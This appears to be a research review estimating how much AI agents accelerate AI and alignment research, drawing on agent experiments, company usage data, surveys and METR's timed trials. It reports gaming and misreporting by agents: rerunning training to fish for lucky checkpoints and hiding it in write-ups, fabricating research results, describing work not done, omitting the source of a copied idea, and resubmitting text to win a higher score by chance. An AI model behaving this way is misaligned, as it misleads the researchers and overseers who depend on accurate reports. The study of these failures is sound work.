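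The original authors gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the alarm paper 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. Their main objection was that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence. The alarm agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". The personality agent picked its traits by hand and trained on a small dataset, with little justification for either choice. Both reviewers found the writing very hard to follow and saw little new in the work.

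Both reviewers found the agents' initial hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. The personality agent had planned to explore for about 42 hours and compare three methods, but it got some positive results from the first method and stopped exploring after five hours. The alarm agent rejected six approaches in its first 14 hours and did not look for another, although it had 110 hours left. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

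Each agent could also send drafts to an AI referee, which made many of the criticisms that the human reviewers made later. In about fifteen rounds, the referee never recommended acceptance. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they needed a better experiment. This doesn't establish Leike's view that judging research is easier than doing it, because the referee saw only bad papers, and a referee that rejected everything would have looked just as good.

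Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's agent software. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on small tests of different hypotheses, and had little left for a convincing experiment or a good draft. It did find a real dataset, whereas the first agent had relied almost entirely on artificial changes to the data.

The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own solutions. Some of the researchers who ran the test acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. The agents also had to hand in a paper even if they had found nothing worth reporting. None of these biases explains why an agent would stop exploring after five hours.

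A supervisor could have quickly corrected many of the worst decisions. Someone who checked on the personality agent on the first day could have told it to try its other two methods. Nobody has tested how much such supervision would have helped, but it is closer to how alignment researchers would use an agent than leaving it alone for six days.

### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that was open-ended in a different way. The agents had a score to beat, but they had to come up with the idea themselves. They had to invent a way of further training a language model that worked better than a strong existing method. Human researchers had recently done this with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen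 the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access.

Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's gain. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of it, but also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to. According to the full report (Owen 2026), Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

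Both agents' write-ups made the results look better than they were. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the luckiest, and their notes show that they knew this would inflate the score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model), but mentioned them only in passing in its report. Sol did not mention its reruns at all. A person would have had to check everything, which would take up some of the time the agents saved.

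This fits what others have found with Sol. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI acknowledges cases of the model "fabricating research results". METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours if attempts that involved cheating counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, but considered neither number reliable.

Two newer models did better on Epoch's task, but their training data probably included the SDPO paper, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented the method. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. It never mentioned SDPO in its account of the work, though it had searched the code it was given for that name. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several disappointing experiments. Both models fell short of the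 original method, as did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper, so having the right idea was not enough to match SDPO's performance.

Epoch's standard is also high, because SDPO is a human project that worked. Many researchers spend months on a new training method and end up with nothing to publish. A score of 15% is well short of success, but it doesn't measure how the agent compares with a typical researcher given the same time and chips.

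### Choosing the next experiment

Agents look much stronger when somebody else has chosen the problem and supplied a good way to score results. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of research taste, the ability to design experiments and learn from their results. In each of eight tasks, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts, the model under test describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, runs the experiment and reports back, so the tested model's own coding skill has little effect on the result. The model then chooses the next experiment, and continues until it has used 40 hours on one powerful chip.

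Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, to do the tasks using the same coding agent. For each task, they asked how much chip time a model needs to match the best human attempt. If the expert reaches a score in 20 hours of chip time and the model reaches it in 10, the model's compute multiplier is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only about every 15 months. The multiplier can grow faster than the scores because an expert may gain very little in the last 20 hours, so a model that is only slightly better can reach the expert's final score in half the time.

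The result most relevant to alignment comes from a smaller comparison, in which Jaffe and Sherburn rewrote four tasks to hide the score. The model knew there would be a final test but not how it worked. Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12, about level with the experts, to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, chance could explain both drops. The comparison is also unfair to the models, because the experts could see their scores. But if hiding the score does roughly halve the multiplier, a model that matches experts on scored work would need nearly twice the experts' chip time when the score is hidden.

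The models responded by building their own tests, and Opus 5 built better ones than Opus 4.5, the weaker model. Opus 5 often looked for public data similar to what it predicted the final test would contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out some of its training data, and scores on that data were often a poor guide to the final score. Building these tests is a modest version of the work that Wen and colleagues expect people to do once agents take over the search for ideas.

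Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas by having Claude Fable 5 compare 540 of the models' submissions with the published literature. It found none with a really new component. But none of the human submissions had one either, and 72% of them combined existing parts. Forty hours of chip time may be too little for anyone to invent something. Models and people do seem to differ over a wider range of work. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Ziyu Chen, 2026) found that strong models propose reasonable ideas but from a narrower range than people do.

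Humans had a clearer advantage in dealing with chance. The strongest experts began by measuring how much a score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. Kirgis and colleagues' agents were similarly careless, dismissing ideas after small tests. This would be a serious weakness in alignment, where a researcher may have only a few indirect measurements to go on.

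### Why proofs are different

AI has been far more successful in mathematics. In 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture that had stood for 80 years, and AI has since solved more famous problems. Such systems can succeed in mathematics even though they can't write an acceptable conference paper, because failed proofs do no harm if people can recognise one that works. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* suggests that OpenAI probably searched through many of Erdős's open problems until its model solved one.

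If an agent succeeds in 1% of its attempts at a hard problem, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 attempts will succeed. If the attempts are formal proofs, a computer can find the correct ones. If they are research papers, experts have to read all 300. Suppose the experts recognise every good paper but also accept 5% of the bad ones. On average, they will accept three good papers and about fifteen bad ones, so only about one in six accepted papers will be good.

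Checkable answers also help in training, because reinforcement learning can reward a model each time a proof is correct. The same is roughly true of machine-learning problems with a stable score that takes little compute to measure. In a contest run by Prime Intellect, agents had to train a model to a fixed standard in as few steps as possible, and they beat the human baseline.

Epoch's task also had a score, so the lack of one can't be the whole explanation. But a training run takes a lot of compute and its score varies by chance, while a computer can check a formal proof with little compute and gets the same answer every time. Agents can therefore make many more serious attempts at a proof, and they can't improve their result by resubmitting the same one. Success in mathematics is encouraging for the parts of alignment that people can turn into theorems, but it is weaker evidence about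 experiments whose meaning is open to dispute.

### Few cases and fast-changing models

Kirgis and colleagues had reviewers grade only two papers, and the reviewers rejected both. This is weak evidence of how often agents fail, because agents that could answer half of all open-ended research questions well would still fail on both about a quarter of the time. The records of what the agents did are more informative, because similar mistakes appeared in both projects and again with a different company's model.

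The models in these tests are also no longer the best. On TasteVal, Opus 4.8 had a multiplier of 0.84, so Opus 5.5 needs little more than a third as much chip time to match it. Opus 4.8 stopped exploring after five hours, but Opus 5.5 might not. Epoch also can't reuse the same test for each new model, because new models learn about SDPO from their training data. It needs a different unpublished or very recent idea each time.

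There is some evidence that newer models still have trouble with open-ended research. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine systems, including Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed a check for scientific integrity, in most cases because the system described work it hadn't done. Astra did best, with 11 of its 15 papers free of violations, against four for Opus 5.5. But Astra also judged the papers, and human scientists agreed with its assessments of quality only about two-thirds of the time. In November, Radar Digital's *FrontierML* reported that five models had fallen below the target on a set of 25 machine-learning problems that require agents to devise their own measures of success.

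### From AI research to alignment

Nearly all of this evidence is about AI research or science in general, so applying it to alignment is an inference. Agents could make more attempts where alignment experiments are cheap to run, but they would probably do worse on questions where experts still disagree after an experiment is finished.

TASTE, the benchmark of paired safety proposals, provides more direct evidence. Baig and colleagues found that Fable 5 agreed with experienced safety researchers on 60% of pairs, and they estimate that another researcher would agree on 77%. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well as guessing. Yet Opus 5 had roughly matched human experts on four of the TasteVal tasks, so skill at improving a known score may not carry over to judging which safety research is worth doing. TASTE has only 92 pairs, so each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points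 either way.

The researchers often disagreed with each other. Their preferences matched only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals. Baig and colleagues raised this to 77% by adding a discussion, keeping only confident judgements and dropping close calls. A reader of the study calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal and that Fable 5 had used very little computing, and thought that neither had done enough to form a considered opinion. More time might change the human preferences as well as the models' scores.

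## What AI companies record about AI in their own research

Experiments test agents on problems chosen for the test, while researchers at AI companies decide which of their own work to give to agents. OpenAI has published the most detailed figures on this use. It reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in its research organisation worked. Until June, agents had worked less than people did. The median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest-using tenth more than $7,000.

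These figures have since risen quickly. In a November update, OpenAI put the median for October at $2,400 a day and the threshold for the heaviest tenth at $23,000. A Russian news report on the update, iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), gives the agents' working time as 5.7 days per researcher per day. Counting eight hours to a working day, that is about 46 hours, or nearly two agents working around the clock for each researcher. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including people who manage projects or look after the computing systems.

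Code is the largest share of what the agents write, though researchers increasingly use them to answer technical questions and monitor training runs. High-level planning is still a tiny share. OpenAI measures these shares in tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This could understate the agents' influence on decisions, because a decision to drop a project fits in one sentence, while the project's code may run to thousands of lines. But people still set OpenAI's research priorities, so the low figure for planning is probably not misleading.

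The agents have become more reliable too. Between March and October, the share of tasks they finished without help rose from 23% to 46% for work that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for work that would take four to eight. Success depended heavily on the kind of task:

| Task | Finished without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
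| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing the software that runs trained models | 25% |

All of these are estimates, and OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate as the models improved. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses the company's data to estimate the length of the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. The estimate is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google.

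### The research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, as a step toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, it announced that it had met the intern goal with a system that can do some tasks that would take a person a few days.

OpenAI chose this goal, defined it and measured the result. The definition doesn't specify how often the intern must succeed or how much help it may have, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the company had missed its target. In October, agents finished only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone, and a task of a few days is several times longer. But human interns also need help, and it is quite believable that OpenAI has built something comparable to one. How much it speeds up research depends on how much time people spend directing it.

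Outside reviewers may judge a company's progress differently from the company itself. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

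In its announcement about the intern, OpenAI warns that it cannot assume alignment will keep pace, and adds that more capable systems can become harder to monitor.

### Why busier agents may not mean faster research

Tokens, code and agent-hours measure effort, which can grow enormously without much effect on progress. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, output for the typical OpenAI research employee had risen 124-fold since December. That cannot mean the employee was making discoveries 124 times as fast. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that OpenAI has not shown that 3.1 times as much agent time yields 3.1 times as much science. An agent that spends all night on a hopeless approach adds as many hours to the total as one that spends the night solving the problem. Arcadia's agents, which kept resubmitting the same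 text to get a higher score by chance, would also have registered a lot of activity.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers were producing about eight times as much code as in earlier years. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality. At OpenAI, the number of experiments per person reached a record in August, but the company also had far more computing power than in 2025, which could explain part of the increase.

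A smaller but more convincing piece of evidence is that OpenAI's researchers now post fewer questions on one of the main internal channels for asking other teams for technical help. Attendance also fell at the sessions several teams held to help colleagues fix their experiments, and one team stopped holding them. An agent cannot improve these figures by writing more text. The declines suggest that agents have removed a real obstacle, although nobody has reported how much it had been slowing research.

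Success rates also come closer to what matters, but they can be turned into a speed-up only if we know how long people spend on checking and on the failures. Suppose a task takes a person six hours, and the researcher always lets an agent try it first. Setting up the task and checking the result takes half an hour, and if the agent fails, the researcher starts again from nothing. With October's success rate of 35%, the average time is

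0.5 + 0.65 × 6 = 4.4 hours

so the work goes about 1.4 times as fast. With March's 13%, it would have taken 5.7 hours, which is barely an improvement. But if setting up and checking take two hours, the October agents save almost nothing either, because the average rises to 5.9 hours. The real gain may be larger than in this example, since a researcher can run several agents at once and use part of a failed attempt. Checking can be slow, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents often need close supervision because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

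### Whether models are improving faster

iXBT reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on an internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. Epoch estimates that leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% higher, a very modest difference compared with agents' working time, which rose elevenfold. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different periods and OpenAI's researchers were not using agents heavily for much of the time.

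METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found a much larger change. After examining internal data and interviewing staff, METR's researchers concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes their conclusions at length.

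Naam gives two reasons for caution. Anthropic had been behind its rivals, so some of its rapid improvement was catching up, and the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. METR's researchers were confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but other inputs could still be. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

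If METR's central estimate is right and AI is the main cause, AI is already noticeably helping capabilities research at Anthropic. Alignment research would then have to go nearly twice as fast to be no worse off than without AI. Nobody has a comparable index for alignment. The closest is the score from an automated audit.

### What Claude does for Anthropic's alignment team

Leike's *Alignment is not solved* gives the most specific account of AI's work in an alignment team. At the beginning of 2025, the team wrote most of its research code by hand. By the end of the year, Claude was writing almost all of it. Claude could also run standard procedures, such as testing a model or training it on a set of examples, mostly by itself. It ran audits to find misbehaviour and did most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did.

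These are substantial parts of the job. The transcripts matter because they are one place where people can spot misbehaviour that has no test yet. If Claude does most of the reading, the team can cover far more transcripts but may miss whatever Claude tends to overlook.

Leike also mentions that Claude models from Sonnet 3.7 onwards passed the team's research brainstorming interview. This suggests they can produce sensible ideas. Knowing which ideas deserve months of work is a different skill, and TASTE provides little evidence of it even in the much newer Opus 5.

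Around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers answered an informal poll about what share of their staff they would give up to keep their AI tools. Their answers ranged from 10% to 25%. A manager who would give up 10% values nine people with AI at least as much as ten without it, a gain of about 11%. A manager who would give up 25% values three people with AI at least as much as four without it, a gain of a third. Both gains are below the 1.5 times that counts as noticeable help, and they cover only labour, so research as a whole might have sped up by less.

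The poll is weak evidence, since Leike does not give the number of managers and people may have reasons unrelated to output for not wanting to lose colleagues. It is also old. When OpenAI asked its research staff a similar question in autumn 2026, the median answer was 40% of the team for three months, which implies a gain of about two-thirds. The tools had improved for most of a year between the two surveys, so the difference doesn't show that AI helps OpenAI's researchers more than it helps alignment researchers.

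### How a company-wide average hides alignment

Most published figures lump alignment researchers together with everyone else. Suppose that one researcher in twenty works on alignment, and AI makes all the others twice as productive but does nothing for the alignment researcher. The company-wide average is

0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 1 = 1.95

If AI had doubled everyone's productivity, alignment research would move twice as fast and the average multiplier would be 2. No survey or usage log is accurate enough to distinguish this from a case in which alignment research got no faster but the average was almost the same.

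OpenAI has published a few figures that separate alignment from other research. Between January and September 2026, the time its staff spent working on safety and alignment grew by 77%, the largest absolute increase among the company's main research areas. The growth came from new hires and researchers who moved from other work, and it sped up after the attack on Hugging Face in July. The increase is probably good for alignment, but it would be even if AI had not helped at all. The figure measures human effort, so it doesn't show how much faster AI makes the work.

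According to iXBT, safety researchers interviewed at OpenAI credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, though models had helped to carry them out. Researchers who work on pre-training, the stage in which a model first learns from a vast amount of data, said they had developed some ideas together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ones. AI may therefore have begun to contribute ideas to capabilities research before it did so in safety research. The evidence is thin, however, because researchers in post-training, which includes a good deal of capabilities work, also credited people with all the main ideas.

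Wen and colleagues expect alignment researchers to spend more and more of their time designing evaluations. Building environments to train and test models is among the tasks where OpenAI's agents have the lowest success rates. If they are equally poor at building alignment tests, AI will help run experiments faster, but people will still have to do most of the work of making those experiments informative.

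OpenAI's records of its computing power also show why restricting other research doesn't automatically benefit alignment. In August, new security rules cut the number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other models onto the chips, which offset about 85% of the reduction. OpenAI breaks these figures down by model, not purpose, so it is unclear how much of the replacement work concerned alignment.

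### Measures that would separate the two fields

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues recommended that companies track whether AI is automating safety research as fast as capabilities research. They suggested testing models on tasks from each field, asking staff in each field how much AI speeds them up, or running randomised trials that compare human and AI work. Tests and surveys are the easiest to start with, but surveys are easy to do badly. METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

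They also propose recording how researchers spend their time and checking finished work for AI errors that reviewers missed. This would be particularly useful in alignment, where a team could double its output but let through enough errors to cancel the benefit. Chan and colleagues note that there is little data on how often such errors escape review, or on whether AI helps safety teams as much as other teams.

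No company appears to publish a direct comparison of alignment and capabilities research. OpenAI comes closest, because it already estimates how often agents succeed and records how much time people spend in each research area. It could probably report separate success rates for each field without much extra work. Naam reports that Google DeepMind published a chart of success by task length when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and that Anthropic has not released similarly detailed data.

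Anthropic has some of the data that Chan and colleagues ask for. It gave METR material that included internal surveys of how much staff on each team thought AI helped them. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". McCandlish defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others a roadmap for going faster. Those are good reasons to keep quiet about how Anthropic trains its models, but much weaker reasons to withhold two survey averages, one for its alignment teams and one for its capabilities teams, since a competitor would learn almost nothing from them about how to build a better model.

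## Researchers' estimates of their own speed-up, and trials that check them

A usage log can show that a researcher's agents worked for 46 hours in a day, but not how much the researcher would have done without them. We can ask researchers to estimate the difference, or time people doing some tasks with AI and others without it. So far, people's estimates of their own speed-up have been much higher than the measurements.

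### Speed and value

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three ways how much more valuable AI made their work, and the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. In one version, respondents estimated how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI. In another, they estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

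The answers about speed are higher partly because people use AI for work they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of an interactive dashboard, which AI can build quickly but the project hardly needs.

A few tasks like this can distort an estimate badly. Suppose someone spends 90% of the week on ordinary work, at the ordinary speed, and 10% on a website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Measured by the time it would have taken without AI, the week contains

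0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks of work

If nobody needed the website, the week was actually worth slightly less than an ordinary one.

METR asked one of the value questions about other years too. The median respondent estimated the gain at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times for March 2027.

The sample was not representative. METR recruited respondents through GitHub, academic directories, X and its own contacts. About 2% of the people it emailed replied, a far lower rate than among its staff and their contacts. People with unusual views about AI may also have been more willing to finish a long survey. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from the work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

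METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff know how wrong such estimates have been and allow for this, perhaps too much. Their work may also be harder to speed up, which would matter for alignment because they design tests of what AI agents can do, and alignment researchers may come to do more work of that kind.

### Anthropic's fourfold estimate

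The highest well-known estimate comes from Anthropic. In March 2026, it polled 130 people from its research teams about Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much as they would have without any AI. The model's system card, the technical document published with it, gives a geometric mean of about 4 for productivity in general, not just coding.

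The poll asked only about the kinds of projects people would have worked on anyway, which should exclude some of the unneeded dashboards, though people can still do unneeded work within a worthwhile project. Anthropic expected the true gain to be somewhat lower, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

In the first weeks of using Mythos Preview, Anthropic staff claimed several times that it had independently produced a major research contribution. When the company followed up on these claims, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. Some were reliable execution of an approach that a person had specified. In a separate survey of 18 staff, only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. The model's reported weaknesses included taste and checking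 its own work.

Ryan Greenblatt writes in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that, taken literally, the figure would mean Anthropic valued its AI tools as much as having every technical employee work four times as fast, including in meetings and while thinking. Greenblatt thought this very unlikely, and would have forecast the Automated Coder years earlier if it were true. Greenblatt guessed that the actual gain was about 1.55 times for all work and 1.75 times for research engineering.

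Greenblatt had made a similar guess shortly before Anthropic announced the model. *My picture of the present in AI* (2026) puts the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of the year. This is an estimate of labour acceleration, but Greenblatt says people naturally ask how long their current work would take without AI, which might be anywhere from 3 to 20 times as long. AI-written code is also sloppier and less well understood, so some of the time saved is lost later.

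These are one person's guesses, and Greenblatt describes them as imprecise. But Greenblatt believed that well-informed Anthropic employees who had thought about the question in detail would choose a number closer to 1.5 than to 4.

### An estimate from the amount of code

Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, avoided asking people at all. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging 8 times as much code per day as they had before 2025, and tried to work out how much more research that implied. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and AI did not speed up the rest, a standard economic model gives a gain of

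8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

The gain is far below 8 because extra code is worth less without extra ideas and analysis to go with it.

This is higher than Amdahl's law would allow if people kept working in the same way, because speeding up half the work can at most double the overall speed. But they would also need at most twice as much code, and Anthropic's staff wrote eight times as much. They must have changed how they worked, either by finding good uses for the extra code or by writing a lot that they didn't need.

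Kwa's answer hardly changes with different assumptions about how useful extra code is. If extra code is useful only when other work keeps up with it, researchers would spend less time coding, so AI would have to make coding about 23 times as fast for them to produce 8 times as much code. They would spend the saved time on other work, and the overall gain would still be about 2.75 times.

The result depends on a line of AI-written code being as useful as a line written by a person. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task. If AI made Anthropic's code 1.83 times as long for the same purpose, which Kwa calls a sketchy central estimate, the real increase in code would be about 4.4 times, and research output would rise by a factor of roughly 2. Kwa also assumes that people divide their time sensibly, but they may write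 more code because it has become more fun.

Kwa thinks about 2.5 times is a reasonable central estimate, although others at METR disagree. The estimate is based on code output from about the same time as Greenblatt's lower guesses, so better models can't explain much of the difference. The calculation counts only AI's help with code, so the estimate may be too low for some researchers.

### What METR found when it timed people

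METR ran its first randomised trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, so they overestimated the speed-up by about 40 percentage points.

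METR knew of no other study that had both surveyed and timed the same people, so this trial is the only known direct check on how far such estimates can be trusted. It casts some doubt on METR's 2026 survey, because the respondents' figure of 1.3 times for March 2025 is close to what the developers in the trial believed at about that time, when AI was in fact slowing them down.

If people still overestimated by the same proportion, the survey's range of 1.4 to 2 times for 2026 would fall to between 0.9 and 1.3, and Anthropic's fourfold gain would become about 2.6. The proportion has probably changed, because some of the developers' trouble came from inexperience with the tools, and both the tools and people's skill with them have improved. The corrected figures depend heavily on this proportion, which nobody has measured recently.

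METR began a second trial in August 2025. METR (2026) reports results for 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. AI reduced the time per task by 18% for the returning developers and 4% for the new ones, so the two groups worked about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast with AI as without it. Neither result rules out a small slowdown.

METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were often missing from the trial. Many developers refused to take part if it meant doing half their work without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to accept this condition. Between 30% and 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Another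 completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI.

A few missing tasks can hide a large gain. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take four hours by hand, and AI shortens seven of them by 10% and three by 80%. With AI, all ten would take 27.6 hours instead of 40, making the developer 1.45 times as fast. If the developer keeps the three tasks that AI shortens most out of the trial, METR would measure only the other seven, which take 25.2 hours instead of 28, making the developer only 1.1 times as fast.

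*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for this selection by estimating what the missing tasks and developers would have shown. Even with assumptions chosen to favour AI, it estimates a speed-up of only about 20%. This suggests that correcting for selection alone would not raise METR's result to a twofold speed-up. But the correction relies on the effects METR observed, so it could be too small if the missing tasks were very different.

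Agents also made it hard for some developers to say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agent was running. METR considers its timings unreliable for people who run several agents at once.

METR has tried to get around this by estimating the time without AI instead of observing it. In its *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), a language model read 5,305 transcripts of work that seven METR staff did with Claude Code in January 2026 and estimated how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long as the staff had actually spent, depending on the person. The author believed that the true productivity gain was substantially lower, partly for the reason the dashboard illustrates. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value in the survey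 that began in February 2026, so people can save a lot of time on individual tasks and still think that AI has made their work only moderately more valuable.

Both trials are now a poor guide to the size of the gain. Developers in the second used tools from late 2025, and OpenAI's agents became far more reliable between March and October 2026. The trials also studied people maintaining software, who do less of the planning and interpretation that take up much of a researcher's day. Still, the trials remain the best reason to discount people's estimates of their own productivity.

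### A change of mind in interpretability

Neither METR nor Anthropic has published a separate figure for alignment researchers from these surveys, and METR did not study them as a group in its trials. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* gives some idea of what such a figure would have to average over. In it, an interpretability researcher describes a project to break a neural network's weights down into simpler parts.

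Most of the work was a cycle in which the team trained small "toy" models with many different settings, looked at the measurements, guessed what was going wrong, and changed the settings or the training method before starting again. The researcher thought that many agents could each run a few rounds of this cycle while people reviewed the best results and chose new directions. With 6 to 12 months of work on better tools, this could make the project 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier, even if AI itself stopped improving. Somewhat stronger agents could make it at least 10 times as fast.

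Two months later, the researcher expected the same improvements in tools to speed up the work by only 1.5 to 2 times, because the project had moved from toy models to real ones. Training now took more than three hours instead of less than one, and the results were harder to interpret. The team also had to think more carefully about which variants were worth trying.

The longer training time could account for much of the change by itself. Suppose a round on a toy model takes one hour of training and three hours of human work, and agents reduce the human work to half an hour. The round then takes 1.5 hours instead of 4, which is about 2.7 times as fast. If training takes four hours, the round takes 4.5 hours instead of 7, which is only about 1.6 times as fast. Running several experiments at once would help, but not if each one depends on the results of the one before.

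Another researcher replied to the post, agreeing that people spend a ridiculous amount of time on routine work. But this researcher had not found that work easy to delegate to agents, and expected to gain more from building better infrastructure.

Both of the first researcher's estimates are predictions rather than measurements, and they concern agents that usually went off track after a few rounds. Today's agents can keep going much longer, so the estimates may now be too low. But the reason for the change will probably still matter. Alignment researchers often start with small models because experiments on them are fast and cheap, then have to check whether the results hold for the models people use, as Wen and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4. AI may therefore speed up the early part of a project much more than the later part.

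### Whether noticeable help has arrived

Most of the estimates above concern researchers' labour, so they can't be compared directly with the threshold for noticeable help, which is a field going 1.5 to 2 times as fast. Greenblatt's rough formula for AI research is that if labour becomes *L* times as productive and computing power stays the same, research goes *L*^0.55 times as fast:

| Estimate | Gain in labour | Gain in research speed |
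|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's alignment managers, November 2025 | 1.1–1.3 | 1.1–1.2 |
| Greenblatt, April 2026 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI's research staff, autumn 2026 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Kwa, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.7 |

Only Kwa's estimate reaches the threshold by this formula. The figures for Anthropic's managers and OpenAI's staff may even be too high, because they are based on how many colleagues people would give up, and Greenblatt argues that adding staff is worth much less than making existing staff proportionally faster.

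But the formula is probably too pessimistic about alignment. Greenblatt is very unsure of the exponent, and Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments often need much less computing power than capabilities experiments. If computing power did not limit research, research would speed up as much as labour, and every estimate from 2026 in the table would exceed 1.5.

The formula also fits poorly with METR's finding that by October, Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, probably mostly because of AI. Greenblatt estimates that this would require about 5 times as much labour. Either AI was helping much more by October than estimated in the table, or other causes contributed more than METR believed, or the formula gives labour too little weight. The first or third would be good news for alignment research, if its researchers get similar help.

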